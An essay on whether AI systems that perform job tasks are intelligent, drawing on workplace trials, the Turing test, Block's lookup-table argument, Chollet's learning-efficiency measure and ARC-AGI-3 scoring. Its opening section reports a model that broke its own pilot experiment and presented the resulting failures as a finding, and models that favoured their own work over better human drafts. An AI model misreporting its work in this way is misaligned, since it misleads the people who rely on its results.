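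Many of the failures involved judgement. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's house style. In November, models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. That may be the most serious failure, because a worker who can't recognise a better draft has no reason to start again or ask for help.

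A score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI can do two-thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. But the researchers had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time and Epoch had partly automated it. If researchers keep removing tasks AI has mastered, the average score will understate how much of the office's work AI can do.

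These results do not refute the second premise, because it is about what follows if a machine does all the tasks, and these machines did not do them. But running a pilot experiment still requires noticing when the experiment is broken, even if the task list says only "run a pilot experiment".

Simulated workdays come closer to testing what happens between tasks. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports on 18 models that had to follow an organisation's rules through nine-hour days, without constant direction and with changing responsibilities. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, while thirteen of the others completed fewer than 20 per cent.

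### More code, a few more releases

If machines greatly speed up some of the tasks in a job, the job's final output may rise by far less. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's account of the study.

A gap of this size can arise when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77, of the original time, so the same team can release 1.3 times as much. (Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.) The shares are made up to fit the two figures, and 180 per cent is the top of the range, but the example suggests looking for the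 explanation in the other 64 per cent of the work.

Some of that remainder takes intelligence. Someone has to decide which features are worth building, notice when a request makes no sense, check the new code and make it work with the old. If AI could do these things as well as a good engineer, releases would rise faster. The rest comes from the organisation and its customers, such as a fixed quarterly release date, a security officer who must sign off, or a backlog in the legal department. One way to separate the two is to imagine that the company had hired many excellent human programmers instead of buying AI. Any part of the gap that would still remain is not caused by the AI's lack of intelligence.

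The downloads probably belong mostly on that side, since people do not want three times as many apps just because programmers can write them faster. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a similar example from medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. The length of a trial is no reflection on a chemist's intelligence. Some of the extra code may also have been experiments never meant for release. The two totals cannot be used to work out how much each cause contributed, so they are poor evidence for or against intelligence. They are better evidence against forecasts that equate faster coding with faster software development.

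### The Riemann hypothesis and the weekend in Boston

Newman opens with a remark by Jack Morris, who found it strange that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend trip to Boston. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics for more than a century. A proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026.

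Whether AI can plan a weekend trip is harder to check. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can do research online, fill in forms and organise a calendar, which are most of the steps involved. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. The test does not measure trip planning, but most people would not trust an agent that fails this often at ordinary computer work to buy a non-refundable fare. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and others who disagree about AI's long-term course agreed that rare errors would keep it failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. The proof has arrived, but this indirect evidence suggests that reliable trip planning has not, so Morris seems to have been right about the order.

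Machines can do tasks that people find hard and still fail at ones people find easy, so a forecaster can't test them on only the hardest tasks and assume they can do the rest. We tend to make that assumption because it works for people, since anyone who can prove the Riemann hypothesis can also book a hotel or quickly learn to.

Ease of checking and the need for private information seem to explain the order better than difficulty does. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that work, but no program can check whether Morris enjoyed Boston. A proof also needs no private information, whereas a good weekend depends on whether he hates museums or promised to visit his aunt. Newman quotes Soren Larson's view that whether agents save people time depends on the context they have, not on their capability. Even an excellent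 human travel agent would plan a poor weekend for a stranger who told her nothing. Some failures at everyday tasks are therefore due to a lack of information rather than a lack of ability.

A mathematician who commented on Newman's essay objected to the contrast itself, arguing that anyone who proved a major conjecture would have to manage complexity, show judgement and find new ideas, the abilities AI supposedly lacks. The commenter allowed that a machine might prove one by a more brute-force method, as in chess. The objection is a good reason not to treat mathematics as one long exam question. Unless brute force produced the November proof, that proof is also some evidence that AI can use judgement over a long piece of work, at least where it can check its progress.

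### Judgement as one more task

The natural reply is that deciding, remembering and asking for help are also tasks, and that AI will soon learn them. An employer can put "tell the dentist if an instruction looks wrong" on the list and test a machine on it. There is some evidence for this reply. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty, playing for long stretches without help. In the freelance projects, the developers improved the results by assigning self-criticism to a second agent, as one would any other task.

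Kapoor and colleagues are more doubtful. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. In their own project, which gives agents long, messy assignments, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that agents wrote. On this view, Slay the Spire is the wrong kind of evidence, because it is easy to check whether a player has won. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the newest models' weaknesses are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe, which would also make them harder to test for.

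Epoch's two rounds give mixed evidence. If the rounds are comparable, Claude's score rose from 65 to about 82 per cent between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's model stayed at 65. Researchers could settle the matter with pairs of assignments that experts find equally hard, one that a program can check and one that only experts can judge. They would give the same pairs to each new generation of models and keep them out of training. The reply is right if scores on the expert-judged assignments follow scores on the checkable ones after a delay, and Kapoor and colleagues are right if the gap keeps widening.

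Even then, a machine might learn every item on the longer list and still do the job badly. To test the second premise, an employer would need a different experiment. Machines and new recruits would first be tested on each of these skills separately: setting priorities, remembering requests, questioning a bad brief, asking for help and correcting mistakes. Those with equal marks would then do the same real job for three months, with nobody doing any of the machines' work for them. If the machines did as well as the people, the employer would have good reason to accept that doing the tasks amounts to doing the work. If they did worse, the list would have left something out. A defender of the premise could always name another task afterwards, but the premise would be useful to an employer only if the defender could name that task before the three months began.

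## Whether good performance is enough for intelligence

Suppose a machine does a receptionist's job as well as the best new recruits during the three-month trial. The practice then has good reason to keep it. According to the third premise, the machine is also as intelligent as those recruits, at least in the ways the job requires. The recruits might still learn their next job faster, but that concerns the other half of the premise, that present performance leaves nothing out.

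### The case for judging by behaviour

Alan Turing gave the best-known defence of the idea that good performance is enough for intelligence in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and replaced it with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes, but it took longer than that. Johnson's article for the University of California describes a 2025 study in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the real humans.

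Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would lose the imitation game. He claimed only that doing well in the game is enough to show that a machine thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* questions whether we should conclude that a machine has some level of thought because it fools enough people for five minutes. Turing's defenders can answer that we have no better evidence that other people think, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts.

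A year earlier the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had given a deeper reason in *The Concept of Mind*. Ryle attacked the belief that an intelligent act is two acts, private thinking followed by public behaviour. People can also think well or stupidly, so if an act needed intelligent planning to be intelligent, the planning would need intelligent planning too, and so on for ever. He concluded that intelligence is a disposition to act well, just as brittleness is a disposition to break easily rather than a hidden event that makes a glass break. A single success is therefore not enough to show intelligence. If a drunk happens to make a brilliant chess move, onlookers call it luck, because most of his other moves break the rules. A good player would also have found good replies to moves that her opponent never made.

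Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, illustrates the disagreement with two examples. A boy can fake a cold to get out of school, because a cold is an infection and coughing is only a symptom. But he can't speak perfect Italian for an hour and only be faking fluency. Ryle thought intelligence was like fluency in Italian, whereas his opponents think good performance is only a symptom of intelligence, as coughing is of a cold.

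Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, defend judging by performance in a different way, by giving up the word "intelligence". They point out that the models that do best on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, are often not the ones that users prefer or that do best at practical tasks. They would measure a model's generality, which they define as its average performance over a whole population of tasks:

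E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(t)

Here f(t) is how well the model M does task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task. If a robot scores 0.9 at handball, 0.6 at badminton and 0.3 at polo, and all three are equally likely, its generality is 0.6. If half of its games are polo and the rest are split evenly between the other two, its generality falls to about 0.53. Dhar and colleagues add that two models with the same average may fail on different tasks, one only on the hardest and the other only on the easiest, so they also want to know how quickly success falls as tasks get harder.

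They use the three sports to argue that nobody needs the idea of intelligence. One engineer trains a robot on all three games and succeeds. Another trains only for handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. A third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three and fails because, in the story, no such quantity could serve games with such different demands. But the successful robot works by learning something that "transfers flexibly across all tasks", which sounds rather like what the third engineer was looking for. The proposal is a careful form of the label version. It may still be a good way to test products, but it can't support the third premise because it is no longer a claim about intelligence.

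### A machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would behave intelligently without being intelligent. The machine has to hold a typed conversation for an hour. A judge can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Programmers write one sensible reply to everything the judge might type first, then, for each of those openings, one reply to everything the judge might type next, and so on until they have covered a full hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. The replies are stored in a table, and at each turn the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the matching reply.

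In a small version, where the judge has three possible remarks on each turn and the conversation lasts four turns, the programmers would need 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 replies. A fifth turn would add 243.

The machine passes because its table has a separate entry for every possible conversation history. Even if the judge asks what they were discussing ten minutes ago, the table contains the right answer. For a longer test, the programmers could write a longer table. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

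This is a serious problem for Ryle because the table, unlike the drunk at the chessboard, would also have given good replies to all the remarks the judge never made. Block even allows his opponents to define intelligence as a capacity to respond sensibly, so that someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still counts as intelligent, but the table has that capacity too.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal processes that produce it. This doesn't mean that a machine has to think as we do. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy, but have quite different mental machinery. Denying that they were intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". The table shows that at least one way of producing the behaviour is not intelligent, but many other ways might be. Block admits that he can't say exactly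 what the table lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing, but we can know that it isn't intelligent without a theory of intelligence, just as we can know that a paper clip isn't alive without a theory of life.

### Whether the size of the table matters

Nobody could build this machine. Block himself estimates that an hour of conversation would need 10^1500 strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calculates that the table would need about 10^17,500 entries even if the judge were limited mostly to common words. The observable universe has room for only about 10^185 of the smallest volumes physicists use.

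Block replies that the machine only has to be conceivable. This is a good reply to the identity version, which an imaginary counterexample can refute.

McDermott's better objection is that the table might be intelligent after all. Suppose scientists write a compact program that models a human mind, and everyone agrees that it thinks. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance and storing them. Doing this for every possible conversation would turn the program into Block's table, and nobody would have to write Aunt Bertha's replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had a mind, we should say that the faster version has one too.

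McDermott is right that the table need not reflect human intelligence. Block recognized this too, and says that a table formed by cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because it only looks things up. A natural reply to McDermott is that the program did its thinking while it filled the table, just as a mathematician who reads an old proof from her notebook doesn't have to work it out again. Still, someone who shares McDermott's intuition can keep the identity version for now.

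Another reply is that real systems have to compress information. A pupil can't memorise every possible sum, so she learns a rule for carrying digits that works for all of them. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought the whole purpose of intelligence was to avoid searches that grow exponentially. We could define intelligence, then, as the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponentially large memory. Block answers that anyone who adopts this definition has conceded his point, because it includes a condition on how the machine works inside.

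Shieber accepts Block's logic but shows that a conversation can test for this condition. He generously assumes that the universe can store 10^200 bits of information. English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, there are more possible conversations than bits the universe can store. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute. If Shieber's figure for the universe were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the judge would need about four minutes.

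By the same calculation, a language model that fills a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, could store replies to every possible conversation only up to about 43 characters, the length of "Could I move my appointment to next Tuesday". Today's models can chat for an hour, so they cannot be looking up stored replies as Block's machine does.

Shieber also considers whether a machine could pass by luck. Suppose a machine gives sensible answers in 75 of 100 conversations chosen at random. If it could really handle fewer than half of all conversations, the chance of this result would be only about 1 in 500. For 750 of 1,000 conversations, the chance would be about 1 in 10^27. These figures apply only if the conversations are chosen at random. Shieber distrusts published transcripts and demonstrations because a developer who knows the questions in advance can prepare for them.

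Even a machine that passes the Turing test honestly and has a small memory may not be intelligent. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, Black against one and White against the other, by copying each grandmaster's moves to the other board. He only has to remember one move at a time. Physical limits therefore rule out complete memorisation as an explanation of good performance, but not copying of this kind. Shieber recognises this problem and says that he has answered Block's argument without proving that the Turing test is enough for intelligence.

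### Failure despite capacity

Jones succeeds at chess without the capacity to play it well. People also fail at things they have the capacity to do, and psychologists have worked out ways to tell when this happens.

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's capacity for language, which he called competence, from performance. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) gives the example of a native speaker who knows the past tense of "swim" but accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". Most people also get lost in a sentence with several clauses nested inside each other because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar.

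Babies seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, even though they drop their favourite toys. When psychologists showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones. They may drop their toys just because they can't control their hands very well.

This kind of test can also confirm that a capacity is missing. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract needed to speak English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, and his vocal tract couldn't explain that failure.

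In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that when a model does well on a task, researchers ask whether it really has the ability, but when it does badly, they assume that it doesn't. In one study, people beat language models at matching verbs with distant subjects in complicated sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Models also solve more problems when they can write out intermediate steps, so a wrong answer given at once may only mean that the model had no chance to work through the problem.

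Any failure could be explained away like this. To guard against that, Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from something else, but this can be hard to settle. Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?" when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the models to count letters, which they do badly unless they can run code. The models are like the babies if Webb and colleagues are right, and more like Nim if Lewis and Mitchell are.

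Critics may also be comparing machines with an idealized human. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures against an inflated view of human abilities.

Millière and Rathkopf call another bias mechanistic chauvinism, which means dismissing a machine's good performance just because it works differently from us. A network that has learned a general method of addition can add, even if no child would do it that way, but one that has only memorised a list of sums can't, because it will fail on any sum not on the list. Their account supports Block rather than the third premise, because two machines could get the same marks in an arithmetic exam, and we would have to find out how they did it to know which one could add.

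### Intelligence as the best explanation

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. The four authors, all then at the University of California San Diego, work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. They start from the common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but most of their case treats performance on such tasks as evidence of intelligence. That case is easiest to assess as an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning a doctor uses to diagnose measles from a rash and a fever.

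1. We attribute general intelligence to other people because it best explains what they say and do. We don't look inside their heads.
2. The relevant behaviour has breadth, from mathematics and language to practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which means strong performance in each area.
3. Current language models show both. They converse well, win gold medals at olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
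4. The rival explanation, that they only recombine pieces of text they have seen, predicts that they will fail at new problems, and they often succeed.
5. So general intelligence is the best explanation of their behaviour too.

Chen and colleagues add that we shouldn't ask more of machines than of people. No human can do everything, and people have false memories and make confident mistakes. Johnson reports that they also describe a superhuman level of evidence, consisting of revolutionary discoveries, but don't require it because few humans reach it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November may well belong at that level.

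Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects to the first step in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour as the best explanation, but he says the inference has to use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. Shoppers can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. A glance wouldn't be enough if they knew that a nearby factory made convincing plastic apples. We know that a person sitting an exam has a human brain and no phone, and that engineers built language models and trained them on human writing. Maudlin doesn't think this is prejudice against machines, since he would be readier to believe that an evolved silicon-based alien was intelligent.

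Suppose an intelligent writer produces a good essay 90 per cent of the time, and an unintelligent one, without help in an exam, does so 1 per cent of the time. A good essay multiplies the odds that its writer is intelligent by 90. Now suppose that a system trained on millions of essays would also produce a good one 90 per cent of the time if it were intelligent, but would do so 60 per cent of the time even if it were not. A good essay from this system multiplies the odds that it is intelligent by only 1.5.

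The possibility of copying is a strong objection to judging machines by essays, but a weaker one when a machine does something nobody has done before. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not have copied the proof, because nobody has proved it yet. Maudlin goes further and says that output alone, however good, could never be enough, because a look-up table could produce the same output without intelligence. But we know that no existing system is such a table, so the question for existing systems is which other explanations of their performance remain.

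Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we can already explain what language models do without calling them intelligent, because we know how they work, having designed them to predict the next piece of text. He says we explain what people do by their intelligence because we don't fully know how human minds work and so have no alternative. To establish that a machine was intelligent, in his view, we would need evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

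This can't be the right test. Human beings would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained everything people do by the firing of their brain cells, and nobody should then conclude that we had never been intelligent. Engineers know much less about these models than Vannacci suggests. They know how the models were trained, but Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, says that "we do not understand why we were successful". Saying that a model predicts text is a bit like saying that an animal evolved to reproduce, which is true of every animal and doesn't show which ones can think.

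### Feser and Story on the definition

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He makes several objections.

One objection to defining intelligence as good performance on cognitive tasks is that the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that need intelligence. Another is that it is too broad, because a perfect imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner can't prove that he has found gold by defining gold as a yellow metal, since fool's gold is yellow too. Both objections are fair against a definition. They are weaker against the argument that good performance is evidence of intelligence, since a doctor can recognise measles by the rash without defining measles as a rash.

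Feser's most interesting objection is that mathematics, language and science follow from intelligence rather than constitute it. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water looks the same and has a different composition. For Feser, intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Brain damage or immaturity can prevent someone who has this ability from showing it. This is a good reason to reject the identity version. But the evidence version only requires abilities such as mathematics to be a sign of intelligence, and they normally are if they follow from it.

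Feser denies that good performance is a sign of intelligence in machines. We know that the magicians Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so we can conclude that they are not doing real magic, however good the show is, without weighing rival explanations. Feser thinks the same reasoning applies to computers because they respond only to the physical shape of symbols and never to their meaning.

The comparison with magicians works only if we already know that responding to shapes in a sufficiently complicated way can't amount to understanding, which is what the two sides disagree about. A brain cell doesn't respond to meanings either, yet people understand things. Feser defends his view of the mind at length in a book, but the comparison adds nothing to that defense. One reader complained under the article that Feser had begged the question, just as he accused Chen and colleagues of doing.

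Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, found a conflict in the *Nature* article. Some critics say that a machine without a body can't be generally intelligent. Chen and colleagues call this an anthropocentric bias, because we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio. Story points out that their own definition is anthropocentric, since it refers to the tasks that humans can do. He counts controlling movement among our core cognitive abilities. The alien can't control movement, so it might be intelligent but would not have general intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it.

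They could answer that "almost all" leaves room for a few gaps, or that moving about is not a cognitive task. The second answer requires saying which tasks are cognitive, which leads back to Feser's complaint about circularity. It would be simpler to drop the definition and keep the evidence. The alien is a good example of something that could be intelligent while lacking a large share of human abilities, as some intelligent people do.

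### People who lose tasks but not their intelligence

Stephen Hawking spent much of his life almost unable to move, and communicated through text and synthesised speech. Chen and colleagues use him to argue that physical limitations don't reduce intelligence. His illness took away most of the tasks people do in a day, including washing up, driving and writing on a blackboard, but nobody thinks it made him less intelligent.

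The identity version has a problem even if only mental tasks count, because people can lose the ability to do many of those and still reason. Aphasia, for example, is a loss of language, usually after a stroke. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with a severe form of it. The men had great trouble telling who did what to whom in sentences such as "Mary hit John", where either person could have done it. Yet they could subtract, and knew that 59 minus 13 is not the same as 13 minus 59. They could also work out sums with brackets inside brackets, although they could no longer handle similar structures in sentences. A man in this condition could still reason, even though he could not do most office jobs because he could hardly read an email or answer a phone.

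In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He would have done a receptionist's job very badly, because he would have forgotten each patient soon after putting down the phone. But his IQ was 112 two years after the operation, compared with 104 before it. He also learned to trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, and got better over several days although he didn't remember having tried it before.

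Even in these cases, tasks provided evidence of intelligence. Psychologists knew that Varley's patients could reason because they did the sums, and that Molaison was still bright because he did well on tests. Someone could also reasonably argue that memory and language are parts of intelligence, so these people did lose some of it, but that requires deciding which abilities matter and by how much. The number of jobs or tasks that Molaison could no longer do is a poor guide to how much intelligence he had lost.

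Complete paralysis is a harder case for the identity version, and it doesn't depend on intuitions about giant tables. Someone who can't move at all performs no tasks but may be thinking as clearly as ever. As Block notes, paralysed people keep the capacity to respond sensibly even when they can't use it.

The identity version fails as a claim about performance. Its defenders could define intelligence as the capacity to perform, which would count paralysed people as intelligent, but then they would have to accept that Block's lookup table is intelligent or add a condition about how the capacity works. McDermott might accept that the table is intelligent. Most people would rather add the condition, and then equal performance no longer guarantees equal intelligence.

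The evidence version still holds, because equal performance can make equal intelligence likely. How likely depends on the test. The machine has to work without hidden help, unlike Jones, and on problems whose answers it has not seen. Examiners also have to check that a poor score doesn't come from a limitation unrelated to intelligence, such as a baby's clumsy hands. The label version also holds, because a dental practice that only wants its phones answered doesn't need to know whether the machine understands dentistry.

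*Turing cycles*, a blog post replying to Chen and colleagues, raises a different doubt by describing human-level intelligence as a complicated "grab bag of abilities", so the answer to their question may be yes in one sense and no in another. If that is right, good performance could be excellent evidence of many separate abilities without being evidence of a single thing called intelligence.

### Newell's warning

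Newell had a similar worry about his own field in 1973. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, he commented on others' papers at a conference on the psychology of vision and thought. He admired the experiments, but psychologists kept discovering new effects, one task at a time, and then asking an either-or question about each, such as whether people search their memory one item at a time or all at once. Newell listed dozens of effects and two dozen of these questions, and feared that another thirty years of the same work would produce longer lists but still no theory of the mind.

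Among other things, he suggested building a single program that could do many of the tasks. One mind does all of them, so the same memory and the same ways of working should explain the results of both a chess experiment and a reading experiment.

In July 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model that predicts human choices, in *Nature*. They made it by further training Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices that some 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and logic problems. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data, usually better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each experiment. It could also predict choices when the researchers changed a task's story or structure. They described it as a step towards a unified theory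 of human cognition.

Other psychologists objected that predicting what people choose doesn't explain why they choose it. Centaur has billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can point to the ones that stand for memory or attention. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks where human limits are well known, and found that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven.

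Centaur's makers can reply that any model fails somewhere outside its training, and that a good predictor can help show what a theory has to explain. For example, they could look for experiments where Centaur predicts people's behavior well and existing theories don't, then work out what the theories have missed. But Newell asked for both a single system that covers many tasks and an account of how one mind does them, and Centaur provides only the system.

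Repeating 256 digits would count as superhuman performance in a test of artificial general intelligence, but it is a mistake in a model of the human mind. People can repeat only about seven digits, and a theory of memory would have to explain that limit.

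## Learning new tasks, and how general humans are

Most of the people in Centaur's 160 experiments were new to the tasks. They read some instructions and perhaps had a few practice rounds. Their final scores would not show how quickly they learned. According to the second half of the third premise, this speed doesn't matter, because present performance leaves nothing out.

### Skill and the practice behind it

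Chollet argued in 2019 that AI researchers had confused intelligence with skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system becomes skilled at tasks that nobody prepared it for. With enough training data or hand-written rules, developers can make a system reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, as IBM did with Deep Blue. The system's score then reflects the developers' intelligence more than its own.

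Chollet calls his measure skill-acquisition efficiency. It depends on what the system knew at the start (its priors), what it met while learning (its experience), and how far the test differs from the practice (the generalisation difficulty). For a single task, a simplified version is:

efficiency = (S × D) / (P + E)

S is the skill reached, D the generalisation difficulty, P the priors and E the experience. The full formula averages over many tasks, weighted by importance, and allows for different courses of practice. It also counts only information that is relevant and new to the learner, so an hour spent rehearsing something familiar adds nothing to E.

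Suppose two receptionists, Ana and Ben, learn a new booking system, and each ends up handling 90 per cent of unfamiliar bookings correctly. D is 0.5, and each starts with one unit of prior knowledge, but Ana needs two units of practice and Ben needs eight. Ana's efficiency is (0.9 × 0.5)/(1 + 2), or 0.15, and Ben's is (0.9 × 0.5)/(1 + 8), or 0.05. Ana therefore learned three times as efficiently as Ben, although they now perform equally well.

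If Ana had used a very similar system in her last job, she might have started with seven units of prior knowledge instead of one, and her efficiency would fall to 0.05, the same as Ben's. If the test had included only bookings they had already practised, D and both efficiencies would be zero, because they might have memorised the answers. These numbers are invented, and in practice it is very hard to measure how much anyone knew beforehand.

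*Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) makes a similar distinction using terms from psychology. It defines intelligence as the maximal capacity to reach new goals. Achievement is what someone has learned through teaching or training, and expertise is strong performance in one field after long practice. A pupil who gets full marks in a vocabulary test she revised for shows achievement, and an interpreter with twenty years' experience shows expertise. Working out the grammar of an invented language from a page of examples takes intelligence. The paper concluded that AI systems had so far shown more achievement and expertise than intelligence, because developers often train them on material much like the tests.

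### Two chess masters

Chen and colleagues argue that AI already has human-level intelligence. They answer the complaint that language models learn inefficiently by saying that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took only one.

Two chess masters whose moves nobody could tell apart are equally good at chess, even if one learned in a year and the other took ten. If a tournament swapped the moves of bishops and knights the night before, the master who learned in a year would seem more likely to win. She might still lose, because she may have learned quickly thanks to a better teacher or a gift for ordinary chess that doesn't carry over. To test whether she learns faster in general, someone would have to give both masters several unfamiliar games, with equal time and help. If the slower one kept up, we could conclude little about his intelligence from the ten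 years he took to learn chess. If he fell behind in every game, the two probably differed in intelligence even when they played chess equally well.

The speed of learning matters more when the work changes often. Suppose a dental practice replaces its software every ten weeks, and staff work at half speed while they learn the new version. A receptionist who needs one week to learn it completes 95 per cent of a full workload, and one who needs five weeks completes 75 per cent. If the software changes only once in ten years, both figures are above 99 per cent. An employer whose work never changes can therefore ignore the speed of learning, but a definition of general intelligence has to cover work that changes.

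Chen and colleagues have a stronger case if their reply is about how a machine was built. Evolution took billions of years to produce a brain that can learn chess, but nobody thinks less of a chess master's intelligence for that. A model's extensive training need not count against it either, if the finished model learns new things quickly. Chollet's formula would count what the model kept from its training as prior knowledge, which makes sense for judging how much ingenuity a result took. But an employer who wonders how well the model will handle next year's software only needs to know how fast it learns now.

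### Games without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which released a test of this kind of learning in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on individual squares. Nobody explains the rules or how to win, so the player has to try things, watch what changes, work out the goal and then reach it. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

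The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on ideas that people share without special teaching, for example that objects persist, that things fall or bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game.

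The score depends on the number of moves. The official formula for one level, as *VISTA* (2026) gives it, is:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Here a is the number of moves the machine made, and h is the median number of moves among people who finished the level on their first try. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the median person scores 25 per cent, and one that takes four times as many scores about 6 per cent. An unfinished level scores nothing. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. Thinking between moves does not lower the score.

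When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Because of the squaring and the weights, it could have finished more than one level in 200, but clumsily.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains where the human figures come from. The foundation paid members of the public about $130 to spend 90 minutes at a test centre in San Francisco, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and received the same sparse information as the machines. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. At first it used the second-best player as the standard for each level. It later switched to the median, partly because one lucky run could set an unreasonable target.

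The foundation describes the games as "100% solvable by humans". Somebody did solve each one, but most attempts failed. In the 25 public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten players finished one of these games, while only two out of fourteen finished another. A forum user called momom2 fairly complains that the scoring sets humans at 100 per cent by definition, without measuring how the average player would score. The formula takes its median person only from those who completed the level, so a machine that matches this standard on every level has done much better than a typical member of the public.

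### Astra's two scores

In March 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5 per cent. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard interface and 99.9 per cent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard interface, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, which puts it in roughly the position of Henry Molaison with a notebook. The other interface keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long.

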